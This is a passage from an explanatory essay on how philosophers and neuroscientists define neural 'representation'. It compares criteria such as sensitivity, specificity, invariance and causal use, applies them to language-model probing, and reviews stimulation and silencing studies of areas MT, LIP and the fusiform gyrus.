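A year earlier, in the preprint *A Philosophical Understanding of Representation for Neuroscience*, Baker, Lansdell and Kording (2021) had proposed a stricter list of four criteria. Three of them correspond closely to the later aspects. The fourth, exclusivity, requires the activity to make a contribution to the behaviour that nothing else makes, so that blocking the activity blocks the behaviour.

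Suppose two face neurons work in parallel and either one can make the monkey press the lever. Silencing one does not change the behaviour, because the other takes over. According to the preprint, neither neuron alone is the representation of the face. The researcher can count the two together as the representation, or conclude that neither is distinctive enough to have a representational role. The criterion also addresses Ramsey's worry about relays, because to call activity a representation, a researcher must propose a mechanism for the behaviour and say what the activity's link with faces contributes to it.

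Exclusivity is very hard to establish because it requires observing everything else in the nervous system that might do the same job. The preprint notes that whole-brain imaging at this level of detail is possible only in some small organisms, such as zebrafish larvae and the worm *C. elegans*. The criterion also seems wrong in principle. An aircraft carries two altimeters in case one fails, and each represents the altitude. The 2022 paper doesn't list exclusivity as a separate aspect, although its phrase "characteristic effect" may preserve a weaker version of it.

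The preprint explains why correlation and causation are not enough for representation without a purpose. Many animals flee from an expanding dark shape in their field of view. The neural activity that makes them flee correlates with the shape, which is harmless in itself. Researchers who say that the activity represents danger are relying on an assumption about what the escape is for. The same assumption lets them call an escape from a harmless shadow a mistake.

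A purpose is easy to agree on for a worm that follows chemical gradients to survive, but much harder for V1. The preprint cites some researchers who think V1 is there to encode natural scenes sparsely, perhaps to save energy, others who think it supports object recognition, and others who relate it to certainty. Two laboratories could accept all of each other's recordings and still disagree about what V1 represents because they assume different purposes. The preprint proposes that researchers state such assumptions explicitly.

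According to Penn Today, Baker's literature review of foundational experiments and major themes in neuroscience traced the field's correlational concept of representation to the limits of early recording methods. Causal definitions are more common now that optogenetics, which uses light to control chosen neurons, makes causal links easier to prove. Neuroscientists discuss purpose less often than philosophers do, though their reasoning often implies a purpose.

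The preprint claims more bluntly that experiments in systems neuroscience usually do not establish that the recorded activity causes behaviour. Even when researchers can intervene, they tend to change a whole population at once, which reveals little about what its components do. Both descriptions can be right, because researchers may mean more by "representation" than their recordings support, as in the conference poll. Neither publication reports how many papers meet each condition, so "usually" reflects expert judgement rather than a measured rate.

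### Three scores and a causal test

*Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026), a Perspective by philosophers and neuroscientists in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, sorts the evidence that neuroscientists already collect into four dimensions: sensitivity, specificity, invariance and functionality. Three of these have formulas, in which s is the feature of interest (such as whether a picture shows a face or a house), n is some other feature (such as where the picture appears), and r is the neural response. H(r|s) is the uncertainty that remains about the response once s is known, and I(n;r|s) is how much of that uncertainty disappears when n is known too.

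- Sensitivity = I(s;r) / H(s). This is the share of the uncertainty about the feature that the response removes.
- Specificity = I(s;r) / H(r). This is the share of the response's variability that the feature accounts for.
- Invariance = 1 − I(n;r|s) / H(r|s). This is 1 if the other feature has no effect on the response beyond what s already explains, and 0 if it explains everything that s leaves over.

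All three run from 0 to 1. The face neuron carries 0.53 bits about the picture. The uncertainty about the picture is 1 bit, and so is the uncertainty about the neuron's response, because it fires on half of all trials. Its sensitivity and specificity to faces are therefore both 0.53. These terms are easy to confuse with their medical uses, where sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test detects and specificity is the share of healthy people it clears. The neuron would score 0.9 on both of the medical measures.

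Suppose each picture appears on the left or the right of the screen, equally often and regardless of what it shows. A second cell fires whenever the picture is on the left and never when it is on the right. An experimenter treats the two cells together as the response.

1. The second cell reveals nothing about whether the picture shows a face, so sensitivity to faces stays at 0.53 / 1 = 0.53.
2. The two cells vary independently, with 1 bit of uncertainty each, so H(r) is 2 bits and specificity falls to 0.53 / 2 = 0.27.
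3. Once the experimenter knows that the picture shows a face, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain about the first cell and 1 bit about the second, which makes 1.47. Knowing the position removes the 1 bit, so invariance to position is 1 − 1 / 1.47 = 0.32.

The scores describe the group of cells that the experimenter chose to analyse. If she analysed the face neuron alone, specificity would go back to 0.53 and invariance to 1. The lower scores don't mean that the brain has become worse at detecting faces, because a later cell that receives input only from the face neuron does as well as before. Low specificity may also mean only that the group responds to several things at once. The two cells' specificity to the combination of category and position is 1.53 / 2, or 0.77.

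Invariance should be read alongside sensitivity because it depends on noise. If the face neuron were perfectly reliable, only the position cell would vary within a category, and invariance would be 0. If the face neuron fired at random, H(r|s) would be 2 bits and invariance would rise to 0.5. The score improves as the face signal gets noisier, even though position affects the response just as much.

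The scores also do not depend on format. An experimenter can use the same method to score the earlier pair of neurons, which tend to match on face trials and differ on house trials.

| Response | Sensitivity to faces | Specificity to faces | Invariance to position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face neuron alone | 0.53 | 0.53 | 1 |
| Face neuron and position cell | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.32 |
| Matching pair | 0.53 | 0.27 | 1 |

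The matching pair has the same sensitivity and specificity as the face neuron with its position cell, and better invariance. But a weighted sum decodes faces much less accurately from the matching pair, and none of these scores reflects that difference.

The separate scores are still an improvement on a single decoding result. Sensitivity to an object's category, like information, cannot increase from one stage of visual processing to the next, but Pohl and colleagues point out that specificity to complex features and invariance to simple ones tend to increase. In the inferotemporal cortex, a later stage, populations of neurons are highly specific to category and invariant to features such as orientation. Decoding accuracy approximates only sensitivity, so a paper that reports nothing else omits what most distinguishes the later stage. Encoding models, which predict neural activity from the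 stimulus, approximate specificity.

### How a missing feature distorts the scores

All three scores can mislead if the analysis leaves out a relevant feature. Pohl and colleagues imagine an experiment in which participants see apples and choose whether to eat them, while researchers look for activity that represents ripeness. In the apple species used, red apples tend to be ripe and green ones do not.

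On these scores, a cell that responds only to colour can look like a reasonably good representation of ripeness. Suppose that half the apples are ripe, that 90% of the ripe apples are red, and that 10% of the unripe ones are. A cell fires at every red apple and never at a green one. Its firing is related to ripeness as the face neuron's firing is related to faces, so its sensitivity and specificity to ripeness are both 0.53. If the only other feature in the analysis is the colour of the packaging, which the researchers chose at random, the cell's invariance is 1, the maximum.

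The cell always fires for red apples and never for green ones, whether they are ripe or not. Once colour is fixed, it therefore carries no information about ripeness, and the score the paper calls conditional sensitivity, I(s;r|n) / H(s|n), is 0. Conditional specificity, which divides by H(r|n) instead, is undefined for this perfectly reliable cell (zero divided by zero) but would be 0 if its responses were noisy. Invariance to colour is also 0, because among ripe apples colour explains every difference in the cell's response.

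Statistics can't separate colour from ripeness if the two always go together. If every ripe apple is red and every unripe apple is green, knowing the colour leaves no uncertainty about ripeness to measure. The researchers need different apples, such as a species that can be green when ripe. Ritchie and colleagues raised the same difficulty about brightness, and the new scores don't remove it. Pohl and colleagues accept that every score depends on the experimental setup. A tightly controlled experiment can also produce a link between features that doesn't exist outside the laboratory, or hide one that does.

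Some failures of invariance are only weak evidence against representation. If a response tracks an event's location whether the participant sees or hears the event, that is strong evidence that the response represents location. A response that tracks location only when the participant sees the event may still represent it, because the brain may have separate representations for vision and hearing. Similarly, if a response tracks a feature only when the task requires that feature, the brain may represent the feature only when needed, and the pattern may even suggest that the brain uses the response in the task.

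### Functionality

A response is functional if it makes information about the feature available to other cognitive processes, and if the processes that rely on this information get it from that response. In the apple experiment, a response represents ripeness when the participant decides whether to eat based on whether the response represents the apple as ripe. Pohl and colleagues give no formula for this condition because whether other processes use a response is a causal question.

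Two kinds of brain area would wrongly pass a purely statistical test for representing ripeness. Activity might spill over from the area that represents ripeness into a neighbour that plays no part in the decision, or another area might monitor the participant's behaviour. Both would carry information about ripeness and help predict whether the participant eats an apple. Researchers have developed subtler statistics, such as intersection information, which measures how much information the feature, the neural response and the behaviour have in common. But none of these can replace an intervention that changes the neural response while the stimulus and the task stay the same.

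The face neuron with the severed axon keeps its three scores and fails only on functionality. A researcher who had only recordings could report "sensitivity 0.53, specificity 0.53, functionality untested" without implying that the neuron helps the monkey recognise faces.

Pohl and colleagues set no minimum score and do not say that one combination of scores is better evidence than another. They do expect a representation to be functional, which is more than the thin sense requires. They also allow that a representation can be wrong. For example, someone who can't tell tree species apart may represent another kind of tree as a beech. That representation's sensitivity to species would be well below 1, though species might still be the feature it is most sensitive to.

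Choosing the feature a state is most sensitive to cannot settle what the state represents. Suppose a neuron fires at every face and at every house whose windows look like eyes. It is perfectly sensitive to the category "face or house with eye-like windows" and less sensitive to "face". If it therefore represented the broader category, it would never make a mistake, even when it fired at a house.

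### Criteria for language models

Evidence that a signal is used is easier to get from language models than from brains. Researchers can read and alter any activation in a language model, whereas neuroscientists usually have to infer what the rest of the brain does with a signal. *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (Harding, 2023) proposes three criteria for saying that a model represents a linguistic property of its inputs. The criteria are applied to a pattern of activations, a property and a task.

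Suppose a model must continue "The keys to the cabinet" with "is" or "are", and the property is whether the subject is singular or plural. The information criterion requires the activations to carry information about this property. A probe that predicts the subject's number from the activations would be evidence that they do. The use criterion requires the model to use that information to perform the task. A researcher could test this by pushing the activations towards the pattern they have for singular subjects and checking whether the model switches to "is". The misrepresentation criterion requires that the activations can, at least in principle, represent the property incorrectly. For example, if the nearby word "cabinet" produced the singular pattern although the subject is "keys", the model would write "is" because of an error in its internal state.

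Most of Harding's paper develops ways to test these criteria with probes and other techniques for studying a network's internals. *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) adapts the approach to the narrower question of when an internal state of a language model counts as a belief. Its accuracy and use standards correspond to Harding's information and use criteria, while its other two, coherence and uniformity, have no counterpart in her list. The paper treats her misrepresentation criterion as redundant for its purposes. To test use, it checks whether a model's answers get worse when an intervention makes the belief less accurate.

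In *Representation in large language models*, Cameron Yetman accepts much of Harding's account but objects that it ties representation to one task at a time. A map of Toronto explains how its owner gets from Union Station to the Eaton Centre, and how she gets between any other two points in the city. Saying only that the map represents the streets for the first journey would not explain the others.

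Yetman is right about explanation, and Harding's task-relative notion of representation is still useful for reporting results. An experiment on "is" and "are" shows that the model uses certain activations to choose a verb, but not that the same activations help it choose between "it" and "they" later in the text. If separate experiments found that these activations also guide pronoun choice and answers to "How many keys?", a researcher would have good reason to stop limiting the claim to verb choice.

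Yetman proposes four conditions for representation that do not mention a task. The state must carry information about a feature, the system must be able to exploit that information, exploiting it must enable robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state must play a causal role in the mechanism behind that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if small changes in the circumstances would not disrupt it. "Exploit" excludes effects unrelated to the content. For example, someone who soaks up spilled milk with a street map is not exploiting its information about streets.

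These conditions are a weaker standard than they appear, because Yetman presents them as sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary. Taken literally, they rule nothing out, so even the severed neuron might be a representation of some other kind. But Yetman uses them to exclude cases. The map also carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, and Yetman concludes that it doesn't represent the ink because its owner does nothing related to ink. That conclusion follows only if a causal role is necessary. A standard needs necessary conditions if it is to stop researchers from calling any correlation a representation.

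### What the use has to explain

Both Harding and Yetman appeal to success and failure in a task, or to behaviour related to a feature, without saying which of a system's activities count as its tasks. Nicholas Shea's 2018 book *Representation in Cognitive Science* addresses this with the idea of a task function, an outcome that a system produces robustly, across different inputs and conditions, and that has a history or design behind it. That background can be natural selection, learning from feedback, the outcome's contribution to keeping the organism alive, or a designer's intention.

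On Shea's account, pressing the lever for faces would be a task function of the trained monkey, because it does so for many different faces in different lighting and the behaviour has persisted because of the juice. Shea then asks which relation between the monkey's internal states and the world explains how it manages this. The relation can be a correlation, like the one between the neuron's firing and faces, or a correspondence of structure, like the one between a map and its streets. The neuron's firing also correlates with other things, such as the amount of skin colour in the picture, but the monkey gets juice for faces, so the neuron represents faces. When it fires at a house, this misrepresentation explains why the monkey presses the wrong lever.

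Yetman uses one of Shea's examples to show what representational explanations add. A squirrel reaches a bird feeder by different routes under different conditions. A description of its muscles and nerves would differ each time, whereas attributing to it a goal and a representation of the space around it explains all the routes at once.

Yetman thinks that tying representation to success is a mistake, because a map can also lead to reliable failure. A traveller who always holds her map upside down will go wrong every time, but it would be odd to say that she has no map. Shea could reply that the map gets its content from the people who designed it for finding their way, and that it keeps that content when someone misuses it. A stronger counterexample would be a state that clearly represents something but has never helped anyone succeed at anything.

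Rosa Cao's "Putting representations to use" (2022) adds a condition on the kind of effect a state must have. In a passage that Yetman quotes, she writes that changing a representation should change later behaviour "in intelligible ways relating to the putative content". Silencing the face neuron might make the monkey miss faces only because it makes the monkey drowsy. That would satisfy a crude requirement of causal influence, but Cao's condition also requires the effect to fit the content. If the neuron represents faces, making it fire while the monkey looks at a house should lead the monkey to treat the house as a face, and should not change its response to a tone. The condition also helps with Ramsey's complaint that a reliable trigger needs no content, because the content can be used to predict which mistakes an intervention will cause.

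*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) similarly argues that a representation's function in a machine learning system depends partly on how later parts of the system use and interpret it, not only on what caused it. A researcher therefore can't tell what function a network layer has by examining that layer in isolation.

### The proposals side by side

| Proposal | Information | Format | Use | Error |
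|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2022 | Activity correlates with the content | No separate requirement | Characteristic effect on behaviour | A goal or purpose provides the standard |
| Baker, Lansdell and Kording, 2021 | Activity corresponds to the content | No separate requirement | Causes behaviour, and does so exclusively | Must be possible, relative to a purpose |
| Pohl and colleagues | Sensitivity, specificity and invariance, each by degree | Not measured by the three scores | Other processes get the information from this response | Allowed, with no rule for identifying it |
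| Harding | Activations carry information about a property | No separate requirement | The system uses the information in a given task | Must be possible in principle |
| Yetman | Mutual information above zero | The system can exploit the information | Causal role in robust behaviour related to the feature | Not required |
| Shea | A correlation or a structural correspondence | The system can exploit the relation | The relation explains how the system performs a task function | Explains failure at the task |
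| Cao's condition | Starts from a candidate content | Later stages must respond to the change | Changing the state changes behaviour in ways that fit the content | A changed state should cause the matching mistake |

The proposals agree most about information and use, and the severed neuron would fail every proposal's use requirement. They give format the least attention, perhaps because information that a system uses must already be in a format it can read. They disagree most about error, which depends on how a physical state could count as wrong.

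The information column is also a problem for states about things that are absent or don't exist. Pohl and colleagues set aside imaginings, hypothetical reasoning and representations of goals because these can occur whatever the state of the world. *What does it mean to represent?* (2022) treats such cases as central. It argues that causal and teleological approaches are unsatisfactory, even if they require a state to influence the response to whatever caused it, because they leave out causal decoupling, the ability of a state to occur without the thing it represents. By that standard, a neuron that fires only when a face is on the screen and then triggers a lever press would not be a representation, although it could satisfy most rows in the table.

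### States that matter only for later learning

Requiring that a representation's information be used seems to exclude states whose information nothing uses yet, such as the memory of a foreign sentence someone has memorized without understanding it. Likewise, a monkey may have a neuron that tracks faces long before anyone teaches the monkey to press a lever when it sees one, and that neuron may help the monkey learn the task faster.

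A stored state that has never been used can still meet some of the stricter standards. Suppose a woman memorises a friend's phone number and never dials it, though she could dial it correctly at any time. Yetman's notion of robustness covers possible situations that never arise, and Cao's condition concerns what would happen if the state were different, so both can count the number as represented. Only a standard that required an observed effect would exclude it.

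The untrained monkey is a harder case, because it has not yet learned to use the neuron to work the lever. One could argue that use begins on the first rewarded trial, when learning starts to strengthen the connection, but this doesn't cover the time before training. On Dretske's account, the neuron does not represent faces during that time, because indicating faces is not enough until learning gives the neuron a function.

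To explain why the monkey learned so quickly, a researcher must refer to the neuron's state before training. If "representation" implies use, she can't say that the monkey already had a representation of faces. She can say, more exactly, that it already had information about faces in a format that a single later cell could read. The objection therefore shows that scientists have good reasons to study states that nothing uses, but it is a much weaker argument that they need to call those states representations.

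### Whether one standard suits every project

A definition that suits one kind of research may obstruct another. Baker has moved towards this view with the three levels he sets out in *Use and usability*. Elber-Dorozko and Gouvêa's argument against premature definitions also applies to any standard adopted now.

The 2021 preprint, the strictest of the proposals, says that not all neuroscience should look for representations, and that work which doesn't establish its four criteria can still be very useful. It asks researchers who can't establish them to describe their results in correlational or causal terms. They lose little by doing so. The Transmitter essay observes that when neuroscientists use "representation" for a correlation, it is often unclear what the word adds. For example, an engineer whose implant needs to detect faces loses nothing by writing that a neuron's activity predicts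 faces.

The stricter conditions are more of a problem for researchers who do want to explain behaviour. Neuroscientists generally agree that V1 represents orientation, and even Ritchie and colleagues, who reject the decoder's dictum, accept this. The preprint's criteria would also require evidence that no parallel activity does the same job, and a commitment to one of several disputed purposes for V1. Researchers are unlikely to adopt a standard that puts one of their best-established examples in doubt. It is more realistic to require evidence that changing the activity changes behaviour in a way that fits the content. Experimenters have been able to collect such evidence for some brain areas for decades.

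## Whether the brain uses the information that can be decoded from it

If brains nearly always used the information that a decoder can recover from them, decodability would be good evidence of use, and calling a decodable state a representation would rarely mislead. Researchers can test whether the brain uses this information in the few areas where they have both recorded activity and interfered with it during a task.

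### Stimulating and damaging area MT

The clearest evidence of use comes from the middle temporal area (MT or V5) of the macaque brain. More than 90% of its neurons respond best to movement in one direction, and neurons with similar preferences sit together in columns. *Neuronal Mechanisms of Motion Perception* (Newsome, Britten and colleagues, 1990) reviews experiments in which monkeys watched a cloud of dots. Some of the dots moved together in one of two opposite directions and the rest moved at random. The monkey looked at one of two lights to report the direction, and got a drink if it was right. The monkey's threshold was the percentage of dots that had to move together for it to be right 82% of the time.

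One set of experiments, on 60 neurons in two monkeys, estimated how well an observer could do the task by comparing a single neuron's response with that of an imagined partner that preferred the opposite direction. For 76% of the neurons, the observer's threshold was within a factor of two of the monkey's. With one neuron, the threshold was 4.4% of the dots moving together, compared with 6.1% for the monkey. A decoder could therefore match the animal by reading one cell, but this doesn't show that the brain uses the cell's signal, because the decoder could do the same if the cell's axon were cut.

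To find out whether the monkeys used these signals, the team passed a weak current through the electrode while the dots were moving, on a random half of the trials. The current directly excited neurons within about 0.085 mm, roughly the size of one column. It significantly changed the animals' choices at 30 of 62 sites in three monkeys, and at 29 of those 30 the monkey reported the stimulated neurons' preferred direction more often. If the current had only disturbed the animals, shifts in either direction would have been equally likely, and a result this lopsided would occur about once in 35 million attempts. At one site the current had the same effect as making another 7.7% of the dots move in the preferred direction, and at another site the figure was 20.1%.

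The effects also matched what the neurons appeared to signal. In one electrode track, two sites a quarter of a millimetre apart preferred opposite directions, and stimulating them pushed the monkey's choices in opposite directions. When the dots appeared outside the part of the visual field that the stimulated neurons cover, the effect shrank or vanished. The lights' positions varied from site to site, so the current was probably not just moving the eyes in one direction. This is the kind of evidence Cao's condition requires, because the experimenter can predict the monkey's mistake from the direction a neuron prefers.

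Damage to MT impaired the same judgements. The day after an injected toxin destroyed 2–3 square millimetres of the area on one side of the brain, a monkey's thresholds were 3–8 times higher in the affected half of its visual field and normal in the other half. Its ability to judge the orientation of faint, stationary stripes did not change. This result alone does not rule out that MT only supplies steady background input to another area, which makes the judgement. The stimulation experiments make that unlikely, since an unspecific input should not favour one direction of motion.

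Newsome and colleagues do not claim that most motion perception depends on MT. They chose a display that suits MT neurons but is of little help to other neurons, and they adjusted it to each site.

### Stimulating the fusiform gyrus

The face area described in Favela and Machery's survey lies in the fusiform gyrus, a fold on the underside of the brain. Surgeons sometimes place electrodes there to locate the source of a patient's seizures, so researchers can also stimulate it. Parvizi, Jacques and colleagues (2012), in *Electrical Stimulation of Human Fusiform Face-Selective Regions Distorts Face Perception*, combined fMRI, recording and stimulation in one such patient. According to East Idaho News' *Brain Zapping Study Sheds Light on Facial Blindness*, the patient, Ron Blackwell, told the person in front of him, "Your nose got saggy and went off to the left." He reported that only the face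 changed, and that the distortion stopped when the current did. A general disturbance of vision would have warped the rest of the room too. This evidence is one man's description of what he saw, and gives little indication of how well he could recognise people.

Rangarajan, Hermes and colleagues (2014) compared the two sides of the brain in *Electrical Stimulation of the Left and Right Human Fusiform Gyrus*. They recorded face-selective responses on both sides, so a decoder could have distinguished faces from other things using either. But only stimulation on the right changed how faces looked. Patients stimulated at strongly face-selective sites on the left reported changes unrelated to faces, such as flashes of light. The left side may still use its information about faces for something other than how they look, such as helping patients find a name.

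*Fast temporal dynamics and causal relevance of face processing*, a 2020 study partly by the same group, repeated the result in new patients. It reports a causal link with conscious face perception for some, but not all, face-selective sites in the fusiform gyrus. Sites towards the back seemed to matter more, but the team had stimulated few towards the front and wanted a larger sample.

Brain injuries provide similar but less precise evidence. Damage that includes the fusiform gyrus can cause prosopagnosia, an inability to recognise faces, but injuries are rarely confined to one region, so they can't show which tissue the patient relied on.

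### Silencing the parietal cortex

While a monkey watches the moving dots, neurons in the lateral intraparietal area (LIP) gradually raise or lower their firing, and do so faster when the motion is stronger. A brain that adds up evidence until it has enough to decide should contain a signal like this, so many neuroscientists concluded that LIP takes part in the decision. *Dissociated functional significance of decision-related activity in the primate dorsal stream* (Katz, Yates and colleagues, 2016) tested this by recording from MT and LIP in monkeys and then silencing each area.

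Choice probability measures how closely a neuron's firing follows the monkey's choices. Given two trials with identical dots on which the monkey made opposite choices, it is the chance that the neuron fired more on the trial that ended in the neuron's preferred choice. A value of 0.5 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one. The average was 0.54 for 90 neurons in MT and 0.70 for 96 neurons in LIP.

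Katz and colleagues then injected muscimol, a drug that temporarily silences nerve cells, in two monkeys. Six injections in MT reduced the animals' sensitivity to motion by 68.5% on average. Twenty-one injections in LIP reduced it by 3.7%, which was not statistically significant, and did not bias the animals' choices towards either target. Judging from the reported test statistic, the LIP data are compatible with a loss of up to roughly 9%, far smaller than the loss after MT injections. The drug did reach LIP. When the monkeys could freely choose which of two remembered spots to look at, they picked the spot on the side opposite the injection less often, and their eye movements to that side were less accurate.

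Simple arithmetic can explain why the area more closely tied to the choices mattered less. Suppose the summed activity of 100 equally noisy, independent neurons determines the choice. Each neuron's correlation with the total is only 1/√100, or 0.1, which gives it a choice probability of about 0.545. Now add a cell that receives a copy of the total but whose output doesn't affect the choice. Its choice probability is close to 1. Silencing the 100 neurons destroys the decision, while silencing the added cell has no effect on it. Real neurons share some of their noise, so the numbers would differ, but the ranking could be the same.

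Katz and colleagues suggest that LIP's decision signal could likewise be feedback from elsewhere, or a by-product of extensive training. Feedback makes choice probabilities hard to interpret in general. *Decoupled choice-driven and stimulus-related activity in parietal neurons may be misrepresented* separates the influences of choice and stimulus on single neurons in two other areas, and warns that signals from higher areas can make a neuron's activity follow the animal's choices even if the neuron doesn't contribute to those choices.

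Eighteen years before the LIP experiment, Parker and Newsome (1998), in *Sense and the Single Neuron*, had set out what would justify the claim that some neurons play a critical role in a perception:

1. Researchers measure the neurons and the subject's behaviour in directly comparable ways.
2. The neurons respond differently to the different stimuli while the subject performs the task.
3. These differences are reliable enough to account for the subject's accuracy.
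4. When the same stimulus appears repeatedly, fluctuations in firing predict the subject's judgement on each occasion.
5. Interfering directly with the firing changes what the subject perceives.
6. The firing does not depend on how the subject reports the judgement, for example by an eye movement or a lever press.
7. Removing some or all of the neurons causes a deficit, "however slight or transient in nature."

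They treat these as ideals, and each one that holds should raise a researcher's confidence. Recordings alone can establish the first four, and LIP does much better than MT on the fourth. With only recordings, a researcher could reasonably have ranked LIP above MT as a contributor to the decision, but the injections reversed the ranking.

### How silencing can mislead

The seventh criterion allows for a transient deficit because brains recover. The monkey with the small MT lesion returned to its old thresholds within a week of daily practice. If the team had first tested it two weeks later, they would have found no deficit and might have concluded that the monkey did not use MT for this task. Another monkey, which had lost all of MT on one side, improved over time but never recovered completely, so pathways outside MT must have compensated for part of the loss.

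Similar compensation may explain the LIP result. Katz and colleagues looked for it within and across sessions and found none. In six further sessions they placed both targets on the same side of the visual field, so that the other half of the brain could help less, and again saw no clear change. But *Deficits in decision-making induced by parietal cortex inactivation are compensated*, a later study of four monkeys, reports that silencing parietal cortex impaired decisions and that the monkeys then compensated at two time scales. Two of the monkeys judged the direction of moving dots, and two judged which of two lights had come on first. The 2023 paper *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* lists two studies in which silencing LIP on one side biased choices towards that side, and one in which it had no effect.

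Redundancy can hide the brain's use of a signal even if the brain never adapts. Suppose areas A and B both carry the evidence about motion, and a later area averages their signals. If either area is silenced, the later area can still use the other's signal. A researcher who silences them one at a time will find that neither is necessary and may wrongly infer that the brain uses neither. Katz and colleagues accept that LIP might contribute to decisions in this way. A 2017 study of how monkeys judge the number of items in a display is titled *Pharmacological inactivation does not support a unique causal role for intraparietal sulcus*. The word "unique" leaves open the possibility that the sulcus has a causal role that other areas share.

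Interventions can also make an area seem more important than it is, because their effects spread. Katz and colleagues estimate that their drug silenced a sphere of tissue about 2.5 millimetres in radius. Electrical stimulation can excite other areas connected to the target, including by sending signals backwards along the fibres that lead into it. Katz and colleagues therefore put little weight on an earlier experiment in which stimulating LIP had altered monkeys' decisions. This is less of a concern in MT, because stimulating sites that did not match the dots' position had little or no effect.

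A null result also applies only to the task tested. Katz and colleagues placed one of the two targets, but not the moving dots, in the part of the visual field that the silenced LIP neurons cover, and they suggest that researchers try the reverse. In experiments by David Freedman and colleagues, monkeys sorted moving-dot patterns into arbitrary categories and responded with a hand movement. According to a 2025 paper, *Effector-dependent neural representations of perceptual decisions independent of motor actions*, Freedman's group silenced LIP and found that it has a causal role in evaluating the stimuli. So the brain may use LIP's decision signal in one experiment but not in another.

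Silencing the superior colliculus, a midbrain structure with connections to and from LIP, gives a more definite result. *A neural mechanism for terminating decisions* reports that monkeys decided more slowly when it was silenced on one side, especially when the motion was weak. At the weakest motion, the delay was about five times what slower eye movements could explain. These results are consistent with the monkeys needing more evidence before committing to a choice. The intervention showed that the area matters, and the pattern of errors and delays suggested what it does.

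### Linking decoding to performance

Researchers can rarely stimulate or silence a precise spot in a healthy person's brain, so many fMRI studies instead look at whether decodable information correlates with good performance. *Is neuroimaging measuring information in the brain?*, a 2016 review, describes one such test of whether the cortex uses this information, in which researchers check whether people make mistakes on the same trials as the decoder.

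In 2007, Williams, Dang and Kanwisher scanned participants as they sorted objects into categories. The categories could be decoded both from early visual areas, which map the image point by point, and from the lateral occipital complex, a later region that responds to objects. Activity patterns in the early areas distinguished the categories whether or not participants answered correctly, but patterns in the lateral occipital complex did so only when they answered correctly. Williams and colleagues concluded that the brain reads out only some of the patterns that a classifier can distinguish.

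This is evidence of use, but weaker evidence than an intervention would provide. If a participant's attention wandered on some trials, both the pattern and the answer would suffer, even if the answer depended on activity elsewhere. Early visual areas could still contribute to recognising objects, since the later region gets its visual input largely through them. On error trials, the information may have been present in the early areas but lost before it reached the later region, so the early pattern can be necessary for a correct answer but not sufficient.

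Studies of this kind sometimes disagree about where the important pattern is. Within the lateral occipital complex, Williams and colleagues linked performance to patterns in the part further back. A year later, *Multivariate Patterns in Object-Selective Cortex Dissociate Perceptual and Physical Shape Similarity* reported that patterns in the part further forward matched how similar people judged shapes to be. The paper attributes the conflict to the questions and the stimuli, since the earlier study used categories that looked very different while its own shapes differed only subtly. If so, which region's information matters to behaviour may depend on how fine a distinction the person has to make.

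The similarities between brain responses can differ from the similarities people judge. *Distinct contributions of functional and deep neural network features to representational similarity* (2018) reports that an artificial network's visual features best captured the similarities between fMRI responses to scenes, whereas people's judgements of similarity followed what one can do in each place. Participants in the scanner had been doing a task unrelated to the scenes, so perhaps they had barely taken them in. But the fMRI results stayed the same when the researchers repeated the scans with eight people who silently named each scene. The judgements must therefore depend on other regions or on aspects of the same activity that fMRI did not pick up.

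*Distinct sources of decision-related signals in visual cortex* (*PLOS Biology*, 2026) combines correlation with intervention. Two macaques judged the direction of moving dots while researchers recorded from MT, and two others judged shapes while researchers recorded from V4, an area that responds to form. The researchers calculated choice probabilities from local field potentials, slow voltage changes that reflect the activity of many cells near an electrode and the input they receive, before and after a drug silenced the local neurons. Any link with choice that survives the drug must come from outside the area. The main finding is that signals from different sources appear in different frequency bands of these potentials. If other laboratories confirm this, a recording might one day show whether an area contributes to a choice or only receives signals about it, at least in areas where someone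 has already done the silencing experiment.

### What a decoder can pick up that the brain may not

In the Williams experiment, the early visual areas carried information about the categories, but in other studies it is doubtful that the decoder found anything neurons could use.

**Confounds that cancel in averages but not in decoding.** Like brightness, how hard a task feels can vary along with the category, but it is harder to notice. Suppose half of the participants find faces harder than houses, the other half find houses harder, and effort raises the response throughout some region. On average, the region responds equally to both. But researchers usually train a separate classifier for each person, and each classifier learns whichever difference that person shows. Nearly all of the classifiers therefore beat chance, and the researchers report that the region contains information about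 faces. Balancing difficulty across participants protects a comparison of averages, but not the classifiers.

Since fMRI tracks blood oxygen, a voxel that contains a vein may reflect the activity of neurons some distance upstream. Veins run in irregular patterns and can give neighbouring voxels slightly different responses to two stimuli, which is enough for a classifier to tell the stimuli apart. The classifier is then using real information about neural activity, but in a form available only in the scanner's measurements, because no neuron uses the pattern of blood in the veins.

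In representational similarity analysis (RSA), two systems can match closely although they respond to different features. Suppose a patch of cortex responds only to whether a picture shows a face, and a network layer responds only to the picture's brightness. The two will match closely if the test pictures are two bright faces (brightness 90 and 80) and two dark houses (20 and 10), because the faces and houses then also differ in brightness. They will not match if each kind has one bright and one dark picture, with faces at 90 and 20 and houses at 80 and 10.

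| Pair of pictures | Distance in cortex | Distance in network, first test | Distance in network, second test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Face 1, face 2 | 0 | 10 | 70 |
| Face 1, house 1 | 1 | 70 | 10 |
| Face 1, house 2 | 1 | 80 | 80 |
| Face 2, house 1 | 1 | 60 | 60 |
| Face 2, house 2 | 1 | 70 | 10 |
| House 1, house 2 | 0 | 10 | 70 |

In the first test, the cortex and the network have a correlation of 0.98, which a researcher would readily report as evidence that they represent pictures alike. In the second, the correlation is −0.49, although only the pictures have changed.

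Even routine data processing can create a pattern. Researchers often subtract the average response across conditions to remove what the responses have in common. If the only conditions are faces, with pattern F, and houses, with pattern H, the subtraction leaves (F − H)/2 for faces and its opposite, (H − F)/2, for houses. So if the remaining face pattern recurs in a second set of scans, the remaining house pattern recurs just as reliably. A region with a consistent response to faces and none to houses will therefore seem to respond consistently to both.

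Better design can remove most of these problems, for example by using more varied pictures or matching the difficulty for each participant.

### Have neuroscientists observed representations?

In *Neural Representations Observed* (2018), Thomson and Piccinini argue that neuroscientists routinely observe and manipulate representations in the laboratory, so representations are as real as neurons and action potentials. They reject the premise of the usual debate, in which philosophers treat representations as theoretical posits inferred to explain behaviour and ask whether the inference is justified.

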